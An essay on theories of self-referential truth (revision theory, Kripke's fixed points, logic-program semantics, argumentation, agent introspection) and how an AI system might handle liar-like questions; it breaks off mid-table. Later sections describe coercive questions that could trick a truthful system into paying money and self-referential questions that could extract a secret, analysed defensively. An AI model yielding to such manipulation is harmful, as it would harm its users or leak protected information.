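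Revision can still settle the sentence "At least one of A and B is true," which holds at all three guesses in the cycle and at the solution. The sentence fails at 000, and a sequence can return to 000 at every limit stage, so it is not valid in S*. It is valid in S#, because it becomes true again one round later. A system that used S# could tell a user that at least one of the first two speakers is right without saying which. Under strong Kleene logic, this sentence is unknown too.

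We can check S# here without going through limit stages. Gupta and Standefer's *Conditionals in Theories of Truth* describes a shortcut for finite definitions, where some fixed number of rounds brings every guess into a repeating cycle. A guess that returns itself counts as a cycle of one. For these definitions, a sentence is valid in S# exactly when it is true at every guess in a cycle. Any finite list of statements about one another meets the condition, since there are only finitely many guesses.

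### Revision as a rule for answering

Revision never reverses a grounded answer. If a sentence gets its value in Kripke's first round, that value does not depend on what "true" applies to, so every initial guess produces it after one revision. A sentence that gets its value in the second round depends only on values from the first, which by then are correct in every sequence. The same reasoning applies to all later rounds, and limit stages preserve these values because they keep whatever has become stable. A system that answered whenever revision gave a categorical value would therefore give every answer that the least fixed point gives, and some others.

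Some of the extra answers are logical truths. "Every sentence is either true or not true" has no value in the strong Kleene least fixed point, even in a language with no circular reference, and Gupta and Belnap count this against the fixed point. Gupta and Standefer give a more everyday example. If we suppose that everything Fred says is true, it surely follows that everything Fred says is true, so we should be able to assert "If everything Fred says is true, then everything Fred says is true." Strong Kleene logic does not allow the last step, because a conditional with two unknown parts is unknown.

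Other extra answers come from loops. The Stanford Encyclopedia has an example with three sentences, which we can call D, E and F:

- D: E is true or F is true.
- E: D is true.
- F: D is not true.

Whatever we guess about D, either E or F is true in the next round, which makes D true in the round after that. From the third round on, D and E are true and F is false. The least fixed point, by contrast, leaves all three unknown.

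The system of D, E and F and the three speakers' puzzle each have exactly one consistent assignment. Revision reaches it from every wrong guess for D, E and F, but from no wrong guess for the three speakers, so a unique solution does not guarantee that revision will find it. The largest intrinsic fixed point gives both solutions, but it leaves "The liar is true or the liar is not true" without a value, which revision makes true. Neither method therefore gives a value to every sentence that the other does.

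| Sentence | Least fixed point | Largest intrinsic fixed point | Revision sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The liar is true or the liar is not true | none | none | true in all |
| Either this sentence or its negation is true | none | true | true in all |
| D | none | true | true in all |
| A, of the three speakers | none | true | true in some, unstable in others |
| The truth-teller | none | none | true in some, false in others |
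| The liar | none | none | unstable in all |

The last two rows matter when an AI system explains why it won't answer. Kripke's theory needs the other fixed points to distinguish the liar from the truth-teller, but in revision theory the sequences show the difference. The liar's value changes every round, whereas the truth-teller keeps whichever value it starts with. So the system could tell a user that no answer about the liar would be correct, and that nothing favours either answer about the truth-teller.

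To do this reliably, it has to try more than one starting guess. If it ran the three speakers' puzzle only once, starting from all-false, every value would keep changing, and it might well report a paradox. Seven of the eight possible starting guesses would mislead it this way. If it tried a truth-teller from only one starting guess, the sentence would seem to have a settled value.

Revision also handles Buridan's trick well. In this trick, a second sentence, "None of the sentences in this pair is true", is supposed to prove the first. If the first sentence is "The moon is made of cheese", it is false in every round after the starting guess, because revision doesn't change the facts about the moon. The second sentence then alternates between true and false, like the liar sentence. Under both revision and the least fixed point, the facts determine whether the first sentence is true, and the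 second has no settled value.

A more serious difficulty is that the classical guesses make every sentence true or false, which is a reasonable assumption about statements but a doubtful one about replies. "Is your answer to this question either yes or no?" gets a stable yes because every guess about the answer is yes or no. But an AI system may also be able to decline, and if it declined, yes would not be correct. The argument for yes works only if declining, the reply that the least fixed point supports, has already been ruled out.

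### Objections to revision theory, and replies

The limit rules look arbitrary. The meaning of "true" doesn't determine what to do with the liar after infinitely many rounds, yet different rules gave three different verdicts on the two independent liars. Gupta and Belnap in effect adopt no particular rule. They consider every possible choice at limit stages and assert only what holds under all of them. This removes the arbitrary verdicts, but it also admits strange choices, such as making a sentence and its negation both true. Catrin Campbell-Moore showed how to restrict the choices so that every limit stage is a consistent and complete set of sentences. For a finite list of statements, the S# shortcut avoids the issue.

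Revision theorists also disagree about what the facts determine. Gupta and Belnap hold that the meaning of "true", given the facts, is the revision rule itself, which the facts do fix. They object that in Kripke's theory the same facts are compatible with one fixed point where the truth-teller is true and another where it is false. A defender of Kripke's theory can avoid this objection by singling out the least fixed point. Yaqūb uses the same revision sequences as Gupta and Belnap but concludes that truth depends on something beyond the facts, because a sequence needs a starting guess and the facts do not supply one.

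### Complexity

Revision theory is also hard to compute. Kremer proved that for some circular definitions, the sets of sentences valid in S* and in S# are each at least as complex as the class Π¹₂, and Aldo Antonelli proved that they are never more complex than that. So no proof system can derive exactly the valid sentences. For finite definitions, however, Gupta and Standefer describe a simple calculus that derives all and only the valid sentences. Each line of a proof has a number for its stage, and the rules for the defined term move from one stage to the next. The usual derivation of a contradiction from the liar then fails, because "The liar is true" and "The liar is not true" appear with different numbers.

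However, revision can take a very long time even on a finite list. Let statement 1 be the liar, and let each later statement say that either it is true or all the statements before it are true, but not both. Successive guesses then count upwards in binary, with statement 1 as the last digit. With thirty statements, there are more than a billion guesses before one repeats. The strong Kleene construction stops after one round and leaves all thirty unknown. This is the right result, and revision would eventually reach it too, since every statement in the list is unstable.

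### Answers that are jointly impossible

In an infinite language, S# can assert a set of sentences that cannot all be true. One example is the endless list that the Stanford Encyclopedia uses to illustrate near stability. Its first sentence is "Some sentence in this list is not true", and each later sentence says that the one before it is true.

If every sentence starts out false, the first becomes true, and truth then spreads down the list by one sentence a round. At the first limit stage the whole list is true, so in the next round the first sentence is false. A round later it becomes true again and the second sentence is false, then the third, and so on. Each sentence is false only briefly after a limit stage, so each is nearly stably true. S# therefore contains, for each sentence in the list, the claim that it is true, along with the claim that some sentence in the list is not true.

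Logicians call this ω-inconsistency. No finite selection of these assertions is contradictory, but no list could satisfy all of them. Critics regard this as a serious defect in a theory of truth. Gupta replied in *In praise of a logic of definitions that tolerates ω‐inconsistency* (2018) that any acceptable general logic of definitions must permit definitions with this consequence. S* avoids the problem in this example because it does not count the first sentence as valid. A system that answers questions about a finite list of statements would not run into the problem, which arises only if the falsehood can always move further down the list.

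### Whether "unstable" is a third truth value

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, revision theory gives sentences many different statuses, as Kripke's theory does, but these statuses are not truth values. "Unstable" and "not categorical" therefore do not act as a third truth value in place of "unknown". At every stage, the liar is either true or false. Saying that the truth-teller is neither categorically true nor categorically false describes what happens across all the sequences, and leaves open whether the truth-teller is true.

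This reply doesn't remove the revenge problem, which returns with the sentence "This sentence is not categorically true." If that sentence were categorically true, it would be wrong. So it is not categorically true, which is what it says. As with Kripke's "ungrounded", we can state this conclusion safely only in a richer language that describes the theory from outside.

Gupta and Belnap argue that Kripke's theory does worse than revision theory with strong forms of negation. Suppose a language contains a word for "not" that makes "not A" true whenever A is false or unknown. A liar sentence built with this word has no fixed point even if we allow gaps, so Kripke's construction can only handle the weaker "not" that leaves unknown sentences unknown. Revision theory can work with the stronger one, and the new liar is unstable like the old one.

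### Stating the rules for truth

For a long time, revision theory could not express its own central rules, "If A, then 'A' is true" and "If 'A' is true, then A". With an ordinary classical "if", one of them fails for the liar after every revision, because the liar and "The liar is true" then have opposite values. Gupta and Standefer solve this by reading the two rules with different conditionals. In the first rule, if A is true at one stage, then "'A' is true" is true at the next. In the second, if "'A' is true" is true at one stage, then A was true at the stage before. Read this way, both rules hold for every sentence, including the liar.

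"If A, then A" is not a law for either of the new conditionals, because they compare different stages and A's truth value may change between them. Gupta and Standefer accept this in order to make sense of circular definitions, and point out that the new conditionals reduce to the ordinary one where a definition is not circular.

In *The Concept of Truth*, Gupta (2026) puts less weight on the paradoxes and argues from what people use the word "true" for in everyday thinking. He holds that these uses support a particular logic of truth, and that only revision theory preserves them. He then uses this logic to argue against deflationism, the view that the concept of truth serves only a logical role, such as letting us endorse everything Fred says without repeating it. If Gupta is right, "If everything Fred says is true, then everything Fred says is true" should be valid even when some of Fred's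 remarks are circular, and strong Kleene logic is wrong not to count it as valid. An AI system could accept this and still decline to say whether any particular circular remark of Fred's is true.

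## How a program can compute grounded answers

Databases and automated reasoning programs have used least fixed points for decades, because many useful rules are circular. Suppose a travel database contains the rule "A town is reachable from Oslo if a road leads to it from Oslo or from a reachable town." The rule defines "reachable" in terms of itself, but a program can still apply it. The program starts with no reachable towns, adds those with a road from Oslo, then adds those with a road from a town it has just added, and stops when it finds no more. The same method works for a finite list of statements about one another.

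### Propagation from the facts

The program first builds a dependency graph, which has a node for each statement and an arrow from each statement to every statement it mentions. It then follows four steps:

1. Mark every statement unknown.
2. Evaluate every statement once with the strong Kleene tables, and put those that get a value in a queue.
3. Take a statement from the queue and follow the arrows backwards to the statements that mention it. Re-evaluate the ones that are still unknown, and add any that get a value to the queue. Repeat until the queue is empty.
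4. Report the statements that are still unknown as ungrounded.

| Label | Statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | The server log records an outage. | true, from the log |
| B | A is false and C is true. | false |
| C | B is false. | true |
| D | C is true and E is true. | ungrounded |
| E | D is false. | ungrounded |
| F | C is true or D is true. | true |

B and C refer to each other, but A is true, so B is false whatever the value of C. C is then true, and so is F. D depends on both C and E, so the value of C alone does not settle it, and the queue is then empty. With C true, D and E form a two-step version of the liar paradox.

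The program re-evaluates a statement only when something the statement mentions has just received a value. Thirty statements that each mention two others therefore need at most 90 evaluations, compared with 930 if the program evaluates all of them in every round. The running time grows in proportion to the total length of the list if the program keeps a count of the unsettled parts of each long statement instead of rereading the statement.

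The program can also use the graph to explain why it declines to answer. A statement whose parts all have values has a value itself, so every ungrounded statement mentions at least one ungrounded statement. In a finite list, following these references eventually leads back to a statement already visited. If a user asks about D, the program can reply that D depends on E and E depends on D.

But the graph alone does not show which statements are ungrounded, as the harmless loop between B and C illustrates. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, points out that the liar and the truth-teller have the same graph, a single node with an arrow to itself. He did prove that if no endless chain of references starts from a statement, the least fixed point gives it a value.

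In an infinite list, a chain of references can continue forever without forming a loop. The philosopher Stephen Yablo described an infinite list in which each sentence reads "All later sentences in this list are untrue." No sentence refers to itself, yet there is no consistent way to assign truth values to the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a consistent assignment always exists if each sentence refers to only finitely many later ones.

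A statement can also stay unknown because a fact is missing. If the program cannot read the server log, neither A nor the other five statements have a value. Following the arrows shows whether the cause is a missing fact, a loop or both. If the log becomes available later, the program can continue from where it stopped, because monotonicity ensures that a new value never reverses an old one.

Majkić (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Strong-AI Robots with Closed Knowledge Assumption*, proposes a four-valued logic for robots. Every basic fact is "unknown" until the robot learns it, and the fourth value, "inconsistent", is available for paradoxes such as the liar. But propagation alone would never assign this value. The negation of "unknown" is "unknown" in this logic too, so a liar that starts as unknown stays unknown.

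### Logic programs with "not"

A logic program is a list of rules such as "The alarm sounds if there is smoke and not a test." The program treats "not p" as established when it cannot derive p. Train passengers reason the same way when they see no 3 a.m. train in the timetable and conclude that none runs. This reasoning becomes difficult when deriving p depends on "not p". Three tiny programs show how the main approaches differ.

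| Program | Kripke-Kleene semantics | Well-founded semantics | Stable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| p if not p | p unknown | p unknown | none |
| p if p | p unknown | p false | one, with p false |
| p if not q; q if not p | both unknown | both unknown | two, one with only p true and one with only q true |

Fitting's Kripke-Kleene semantics applies Kripke's construction directly. It combines all the rules for p into one, so that p holds exactly when the conditions of at least one rule hold, and then runs the strong Kleene rounds. A statement with no rules is false. The program "p if not p" behaves like the liar and "p if p" like the truth-teller, so both leave p unknown.

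*Unfounded Sets and Well-Founded Semantics for General Logic Programs* (Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf, 1988) added a step to each round. The program looks for an unfounded set, which is a group of statements where every rule for deriving a member either has a condition that already fails or requires some member of the group to be true. No member can be derived first, so the program makes them all false. In "p if p", the statement p is an unfounded set by itself.

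The travel database shows why this is sensible. Suppose two towns on an island have roads only to each other. By the rule, each is reachable if the other is, so the Kripke-Kleene semantics leaves it unknown whether either is reachable. The well-founded semantics makes both unreachable, which is the answer a traveller needs. Kripke's learner, by contrast, has no reason to deny the truth-teller just because she failed to derive it.

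An AI system that followed the well-founded semantics would answer no to "Will you answer yes to this question?" Yes would be just as consistent, so the system would be choosing no by convention. The result also depends on the wording. Suppose we replace "p if p" with "p if not q" and "q if not p", where q means that p is false. Classically, p can still be either true or false, as with a truth-teller. But p and q now depend on each other only through "not", so they do not form an unfounded set, and both stay unknown. A user could therefore switch the system between answering no and declining to answer by adding a double negation. Kripke's construction gives "unknown" for both wordings, which makes it a better default for self-referential questions. The well-founded semantics suits databases in which a missing entry means no.

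The computer scientists Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz took another approach, in which a program can have several solutions, called stable models. To test a guess about which statements are true, we delete every rule with a condition "not r" where we guessed that r is true. We then drop the remaining "not" conditions, because the guess satisfies them. The remaining rules contain no "not", so we can derive their consequences step by step, as with the reachable towns. The guess is a stable model if these consequences are exactly the statements we guessed were true.

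The rule "p if not p" has no stable model. Guessing that p is false reduces the rule to the fact p, which makes p true. Guessing that p is true removes the rule, so nothing supports p and it comes out false.

In *The Well-Founded Model*, Baumgartner compares the approaches on a game where a position is winning if some move leads from it to a position that is not winning. The only moves are from c to d, from a to b, and from b to a. No move leads from d, so d is not winning and c is. The well-founded semantics leaves a and b unknown, while the stable model semantics gives two models, one in which a is winning and one in which b is. The players can move between a and b forever, so neither position is a forced win. "Unknown" therefore corresponds to a draw here, while each stable model labels one of the two drawn positions as winning.

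### Arguments that attack one another

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung used a least fixed point to decide which arguments to accept when they conflict. His theory depends only on which arguments attack which, not on their content.

Suppose a bulletin lists a bridge as closed, a later notice withdraws the bulletin, and the council states that the notice is a forgery. Nothing attacks the council's statement, so we accept it and reject the notice. Nothing else attacks the bulletin, so we accept it too and conclude that the bridge is closed. We repeat this process until nothing changes, and the accepted arguments form the grounded extension.

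For any set of arguments S, let F(S) be the set of arguments whose attackers are all attacked by members of S. Adding arguments to S can only add arguments to F(S), so F is monotone, and the grounded extension is its least fixed point. An argument that attacks itself resembles the liar, and two arguments that attack each other resemble "p if not q; q if not p". Under the grounded extension, the arguments in each case stay undecided unless an accepted argument from outside attacks one of them. The theory has no equivalent of "p if p", because its only relation is attack.

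Dung's theory also allows less cautious solutions. One kind is a set of arguments that don't attack one another but together attack every argument outside the set. Suppose two witnesses contradict each other, either one's testimony would refute a suspect's alibi, and the alibi is the only objection to the claim that the suspect was at the scene. The grounded extension is empty. There are two solutions of the other kind, one for each witness, and both leave out the alibi and include the claim that the suspect was there.

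### Answering when all solutions agree

The witnesses illustrate an alternative to the least fixed point. A system could answer yes if a statement is true in every solution, answer no if it is false in every solution, and decline to answer otherwise. This rule would also find the unique solution to Bae's puzzle of the three speakers, which the least fixed point misses.

The well-founded semantics can also miss a unique solution. Van Gelder and colleagues proved that when it makes every statement true or false, the result is the only stable model, but the converse can fail. The program "p if not q; q if not p; p if not p" has only one stable model, in which p is true and q is false, but the well-founded semantics leaves both unknown.

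The same program also shows why a missing answer may be worth accepting. Without "p if not p", the program has two stable models, and nothing favours p over q. Adding that rule eliminates the model in which p is false, since p would then have to be true. If we add "q if not q" instead, q is true and p is false. Whoever adds the last rule can therefore choose the answer without supplying any evidence, as in Buridan's trick.

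Programmers use such rules to exclude unwanted solutions, for example timetables in which a teacher has two classes at once. This is reasonable when they control all the rules, but if a chatbot reasoned this way, its users could manipulate its answers by adding rules of their own.

The witnesses contradict each other, so they may both be wrong, and then nothing refutes the alibi. The two solutions agree only because each accepts one of the witnesses.

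The rival rule also has trouble with a single liar sentence, because adding one to an otherwise consistent list leaves the whole list with no consistent assignment. Every statement is then trivially true in all solutions, since there are none, so the program has to check that a solution exists before it answers. It can keep the liar from affecting unrelated statements by solving unconnected parts of the graph separately. Propagation needs no such precaution, because an unrelated liar doesn't affect the other statements.

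### The cost of searching for solutions

Finding a solution can also be much harder than propagation. Deciding whether a list of statements has a consistent assignment is NP-complete. This means a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

This is because any set of conditions on yes-or-no choices, such as the requirements for a timetable, can be turned into a list of self-referential statements. A truth-teller, which can be either true or false, represents each choice. The list also includes the statement "The choices break a condition and this statement is not true." This added statement is false if the choices meet the conditions, and becomes a liar sentence if they break one. The list therefore has a consistent assignment exactly when the conditions can all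 be met.

The complementary problem, checking that a statement is true in every solution, is coNP-complete. One counterexample refutes the claim, but there is no known way to give a short, easily checked proof in every case that no counterexample exists. The well-founded semantics takes far less time to compute. Each round of the computation takes time proportional to the program's length and settles at least one more statement, so the total time grows at most with the square of the length.

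| Method | Time for a finite system | Finds every unique solution |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Kleene propagation | proportional to its length | no |
| Well-founded semantics | at most proportional to the square of its length | no |
| Answer if all solutions agree | coNP-complete | yes |

*NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) similarly proves that the general problem of an AI system checking whether its instructions have a consistent interpretation is NP-complete. In one example, the instructions are to be helpful, to be honest and to protect privacy. Each has two possible readings, so there are eight combinations to check, and some of the readings conflict. Young argues that a system which answers complex questions of this kind at ordinary speed cannot be checking completely.

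That inference is hasty, because a result about the hardest large cases implies little about small ones, and a computer can check eight combinations almost instantly. Young also assumes that NP-hard problems typically take exponential time in the worst case, but whether they even need more than polynomial time is an open question.

The two methods also differ when a program runs out of time. Any answers it has already found by propagation are correct, but if it has searched and found a thousand solutions in which p is true, it still cannot answer yes, because p might be false in the next one.

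### Agents that reason about their own beliefs

AI researchers encountered these problems when they tried to build agents that could reason about themselves. In *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bolander explains that agents need this ability to help others without getting in their way, and to learn by noticing gaps in their own knowledge. His thesis describes a robot that knows the positions of three blocks. A user asks it to put a striped block on a dotted one, but the robot has no information about the striped block. It should ask where that block is, so it has to recognise that it doesn't know.

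But "I know nothing about the striped block" is itself about the striped block. If the robot knows this sentence, it knows something about the block, so the sentence is false. Bolander showed that a formal version makes the robot's knowledge base inconsistent if we also assume that everything the robot knows is true. In classical logic, the robot could then derive any conclusion.

To repair the sentence, he first restricted it to knowledge of sentences that do not mention knowledge. This is not enough if the robot knows the laws of logic, because it then knows that the striped block either is or is not on the floor. So he restricted the sentence further, to simple claims such as "The striped block is on the floor" and their negations.

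The difficulty goes beyond this example. In 1963 the logician Richard Montague proved that a theory containing arithmetic becomes inconsistent if its knowledge predicate obeys four plausible principles. The principles are that everything known is true, that this first principle is itself known, that the theorems of arithmetic are known, and that anything that follows from known sentences by a simple "if-then" step is known. The proof uses the sentence "This sentence is not known."

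Bolander found a similar contradiction without assuming that the agent's beliefs are true. Suppose an agent believes arithmetic and the simple consequences of its beliefs, never believes a contradiction, and always knows whether it believes a given sentence. Let β be the sentence "I do not believe β." If the agent believes β, it believes that it does not believe β. By introspection it also believes that it does believe β, which is a contradiction. So it does not believe β. By introspection it believes that it does not believe β, which is β itself, so it believes β after all.

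Many researchers responded by treating "knows that" as an operator. Like "not", an operator attaches to a complete sentence, so it cannot express a generalisation such as "Some of my beliefs are false." Perlis (1988) showed in *Languages with Self-Reference II* that logics with a belief operator are no safer once they have the same means of self-reference, which he considered essential to ordinary reasoning. For example, discussing what would have happened if someone had said "John" instead of "Mr. Smith" requires talking about a sentence and changing part of it.

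Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque instead kept the knowledge predicate and proved in 1988 that Montague's principles are consistent when applied only to "regular" sentences. In a regular sentence, "known" always applies to a particular sentence that is written out in full and is itself regular. This permits "I know that I do not know that the striped block is on the white one", but an operator could express that too. It excludes general claims about everything someone knows, which were the main reason for using a predicate.

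Bolander extended the result using a least fixed point. For every sentence S outside a permitted class, he removed the arrow from "S is known" to S in the dependency graph. With a suitable class, no endless chains of references remain, so propagation makes every sentence true or false. The resulting assignment satisfies all the principles for the permitted sentences.

His class includes "Ole knows that Bill knows everything Sue knows about cool jazz", but not "Bill knows everything Sue knows about cool jazz", because only the longer sentence keeps its generalisation inside a quotation. He calls the permitted sentences grounded, but he uses the word to describe only their form. Kripke's test also depends on the facts, so it can settle harmless generalisations that a restriction on form excludes.

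These theorems concern a fixed set of beliefs, and Perlis pointed out that reasoning can change the set. An agent with exactly two beliefs might notice this and conclude, "I have exactly two beliefs." It would then have three, so the new belief would be false, though "I have at least two beliefs" would have remained true. Propagation has the same limitation because it evaluates a fixed list. If a system adds its answers to the list, it has to evaluate the list again, and an earlier answer about the list may no longer be correct.

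## Questions about the reply itself, including those that force an action

"Will you answer no to this question?" is easier to deal with than the liar sentence because it is about which word the system will produce, and anyone can check that once the system has replied. The liar sentence is about its own truth, and even an outside observer reaches a contradiction by calling it true or untrue.

### What each reply makes true

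A system asked "Will you answer no to this question?" would be wrong whether it answered yes or no. If it declines, the correct answer is no, because it has not answered no. An onlooker can give that answer, but the system can't, because it would then have answered no.

A truth that one particular speaker cannot state is not paradoxical. A person cannot truthfully say "I am not speaking now" aloud, but someone else can truthfully say it about her. Colomina-Almiñana and Stinga count a question as inadmissible only for gods who cannot answer it, and they add that a question's admissibility can change during the conversation. Someone who doesn't yet know which god is which is not allowed to ask any of them whether he will answer no, but once she has identified the lying god, she may ask him.

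Either yes or no would be a correct answer to "Will you answer yes to this question?" If the system declines, it has not answered yes, so the correct answer is no. The system could have given that answer, whereas with the liar-like question it could not have given the correct one. The reason to decline anyway is that yes would have been just as correct.

When a system evaluates a question like this, it has to treat its own reply as unknown, even if it could predict it. The prediction holds only if the evaluation ends as predicted, so relying on it would be circular. For example, a system that knows its own habits might reason, "I always decline questions like this, so I will not answer no, so the correct answer is no." This reasoning is sound only as long as the system does not act on it, because answering no would make the premise false.

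Wintein (2012), in *Playing with Truth*, discusses the same argument in the puzzle of the gods. He restates Rabern and Rabern's question about B, using an object that is red, yellow or green instead of a god who is Zephyr, Eurus or Aeolus. If the object is red, the truthful god cannot answer. But if he stays silent, the correct answer is no, and it seems he should have said so. Wintein blocks this step by adding that the god gives the correct answer, whether yes or no, only if he can do so without contradicting himself. Here he can't, so he may stay silent.

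The proviso has a different effect on "Will you answer yes to this question?" If the god stayed silent, the correct answer would be no, and he could give it without contradicting himself, so he has to speak. But the proviso does not determine which answer he gives. Under the least fixed point, he would stay silent.

Wintein's formal model gives the same result here as the least fixed point. It first runs Kripke's construction and then makes the god silent on exactly the ungrounded questions. However, when the god is silent on the question about the red object, the model makes "The god is silent" true but leaves "The god answers no" without a truth value, even though a silent god has not answered no. Wintein does not claim that the model is adequate in general.

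An AI system can avoid this gap by treating its reply as unknown while it evaluates the question, and as an ordinary fact once it has replied. If the user then asks, "Did you answer no to my last question?", the system can truthfully say no, which it could not do in its earlier reply.

### Questions that force an action

In *The Riddle of Scheherezade and Other Amazing Puzzles, Ancient & Modern*, the logician Raymond Smullyan introduced "Coercive Logic", which concerns questions that a truthful person can answer only by doing something. Suppose you have promised to answer the next question truthfully with yes or no, and someone asks, "Is it the case that you will answer no to this question or pay me a million dollars?"

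The question is whether at least one of two things is true: you answer no, or you pay. If you answer no, the first is true, so your answer is wrong whether or not you pay. To keep your promise, you therefore have to answer yes. The first is then false, so you must also pay to make your answer correct.

The problem is the promise, because nobody can guarantee a truthful yes or no to every question. If the questioner replaces the payment with something impossible, such as making 2 + 2 equal 5, neither answer can be truthful. Two questioners can also make incompatible demands. Suppose Alice asks whether you will answer no to her question or pay her, and Bob asks whether you will answer no to his question or never pay Alice. To answer truthfully, you would have to say yes to both, and then both pay Alice and never pay her.

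You don't have to pay if you may decline to answer. If you decline, N is false, so N ∨ P is true exactly when you pay, and you are free not to. If you don't pay, the correct answer to the question is no, which an onlooker can give truthfully but you could not.

An AI system following the default would first determine whether, independently of the question, it will pay. If it has already authorised the payment, P is true, "unknown or true" is true, and it can answer yes. If it has no access to money, P is false, "unknown or false" is unknown, and it declines. If the payment is still up to the system, it should decide as it would have without the question, then evaluate the question with that decision as a fact.

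The questioner can make the same demand in other words. In the table, "if" is the conditional of classical logic, which is true whenever its first part is false.

| Question | Truthful reply if only yes and no are allowed | Correct answer if the system declines and does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Will you answer no to this question or pay me? | yes, and pay | no |
| Is it true that if you answer yes to this question, you will pay me? | yes, and pay | yes |
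| Will you answer no to this question and not pay me? | no, and pay | no |

Always answering no to suspicious questions would not protect a system, because a no to the last wording forces the payment. The first two wordings are equivalent as long as yes and no are the only replies, because "you answer no" then means the same as "you do not answer yes". If the system can also decline to answer, the two wordings are no longer equivalent, and an onlooker would answer them differently.

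### Curry's paradox

The wording with "if" resembles Curry's paradox, named after the logician Haskell Curry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the paradox with a proof that Santa Claus exists. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then Santa Claus exists."

1. Suppose that C is true.
2. Then what it states holds: if C is true, Santa Claus exists.
3. Since we supposed that C is true, Santa Claus exists.
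4. So we have shown that if C is true, Santa Claus exists.
5. But that is C itself, so C is true.
6. By steps 4 and 5, Santa Claus exists.

A truthful system could reason its way into paying in much the same way. A user asks, "Is it true that if you answer yes to this question, you will pay me?" The system reasons, "Suppose I answer yes. My answers are true, so the conditional holds, and I have answered yes, so I will pay. Therefore, if I answer yes, I will pay, which is what the user asked. So the answer is yes." It answers yes and then has to pay to keep its answer true.

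The mistake is to assume that an answer is true while the system is still considering whether to give it. Under the default, the system can't use that premise because it is circular. The conditional may still be true, since a system that never answers falsely would not say yes without paying. But the conditional is also true if the system declines, so it gives the system no reason to pay.

The wording with "or" has a counterpart too, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sentence "Either this sentence is not true or 1 = 0." If the sentence were not true, its first half would hold, which would make the whole sentence true. So it must be true, and one of its halves must hold. The first can't, so 1 = 0. This is the argument for paying, with "not true" in place of "you answer no" and "1 = 0" in place of the payment. Unlike 1 = 0, however, the payment is something the speaker can make happen.

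Strong Kleene logic gives this sentence no value, because its first half is unknown and its second half is false. If the second half were "Snow is white", the whole sentence would be true, but only because snow is white. So a circular sentence of this kind can never provide evidence for the claim inside it.

Some logicians block Curry's argument by changing the rules of inference. In the noncontractive logics that the encyclopedia describes, using an assumption twice is not the same as using it once. Curry's argument uses "C is true" twice, once to obtain the conditional and once to apply it. Someone facing a coercive question needs a third reply, besides yes and no, rather than a new logic, because her problem concerns spoken words and payments, which classical logic can handle.

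### What a questioner learns when the system declines

A third possible reply also lets a question distinguish more possibilities. Rabern and Rabern found that two questions are enough to solve Boolos's puzzle, in which three gods can stand in six different orders. Two yes-no answers can distinguish at most four possibilities, but a god's exploding head counts as a third outcome, so two questions can distinguish up to nine. Rabern and Rabern's question about Zephyr, Eurus and Aeolus distinguishes three possibilities by itself.

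They also use explosions to identify a single god, in a version of the puzzle where Random says yes or no by tossing a coin. The questioner first asks whether the god will answer with his word for no. If his head explodes, he is the truthful god. If not, she asks whether he will answer with his word for yes. The lying god can't answer this, because either answer would be true, so if the god's head explodes, he is the liar. If he survives both questions, he is Random.

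The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example: "It is raining, and this sentence is false." The sentence is paradoxical if it is raining and false otherwise. A user could similarly ask, "Is it raining, and will you answer no to this question?" A truthful system that knows the weather will answer no if it isn't raining and decline to answer if it is, so the user learns the weather either way.

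"Will you answer no to this question, and is it raining?" has the same form as "Will you answer no to this question and not pay me?", but the system can control whether it pays and not whether it rains. If it must answer the payment question truthfully, it has to say no and pay. If it is raining, neither yes nor no is a truthful answer to the rain question, so the system's failure to answer reveals that it is raining.

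Colomina-Almiñana and Stinga prove that if the questioner may ask only admissible questions, she needs three. But a gatekeeper who blocks unanswerable questions would have to block Rabern and Rabern's question if B is Zephyr and let it through otherwise. The questioner would learn from whether it was blocked exactly what she would have learned from the explosion.

Silence can be informative even when the question is not self-referential. In a two-question solution by the philosopher Gabriel Uzquiano, which Wintein sets out formally, the truthful god and the liar cannot predict what Random will say. The questioner asks A whether he and B would give the same answer to some plain question. If B is Random, A doesn't know and can't reply. If A replies, B is not Random. Either way, she has found a god who is not Random, and she asks him the same thing about C. The two responses identify all three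 gods.

Uzquiano then made the puzzle harder by letting Random stay silent as well, depending on the roll of a three-sided die. Wheeler and Barahona proved in *Why the hardest logic puzzle ever cannot be solved in less than three questions* that two questions are no longer enough. The first god questioned might be Random, whose response reveals nothing about the order of the other two, so two of the six orders remain possible after any response. Each of the other four orders must allow at least one of the three possible responses, so some response leaves at least two of them possible, for a total of at least four. A second question can distinguish only three. Silence is less informative in this version because it can have more than one cause, but three questions are still enough.

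Giving reasons for declining has the opposite effect. Wintein notes that if the god reacts differently to liar-like and truth-teller-like questions, one question can separate four possibilities. For an object that is black, green, yellow or red, the question could be:

- you will answer no and the object is black, or
- you will answer yes and the object is green, or
- the object is yellow?

The answer is yes if the object is yellow and no if it is red. If it is black, the question reduces to "Will you answer no?", and if it is green, it reduces to "Will you answer yes?" A system that explains which kind of circularity it has found therefore reveals the colour in every case.

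The savings add up over several questions. To single out one of a thousand possibilities, a user needs ten questions if the system answers only yes or no, seven if it can also decline, and five if it also says which kind of circularity made it decline. Unlike a god whose head has exploded, a chatbot can take another question after declining. *Assertoric Semantics and the Computational Power of Self-Referential Truth* (2012), also by Wintein, uses such gains in efficiency to argue against the common assumption that liar sentences are useless.

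Usually this does no harm, because the user could have asked about the colour or the weather directly. It matters when the system has to keep a secret, such as whether a merger will go ahead. Suppose a user asks, "Will the merger go ahead, and will you answer no to this question?" Under the default, the system would answer no if the merger is off and decline if it is on. To keep the secret, it has to refuse in the same words in both cases, before it evaluates the question.

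A system with a secret has to check whether its reply would change if the secret were different, because a reply can reveal the secret even when the question doesn't mention it. Wheeler and Barahona imagine gods who refuse every direct question about anyone's identity. The questioner can still identify them by asking one god whether he and another god will always give different answers to the question "Is Lisbon south of Oxford?"

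### Questions that mention declining

A user can also ask about declining to answer. The table shows what happens with three such questions if the system can only answer yes, answer no or decline.

| Question | Yes | No | Correct answer if the system declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will you do anything other than answer yes? | wrong | wrong | yes |
| Will you do anything other than answer no? | correct | correct | yes |
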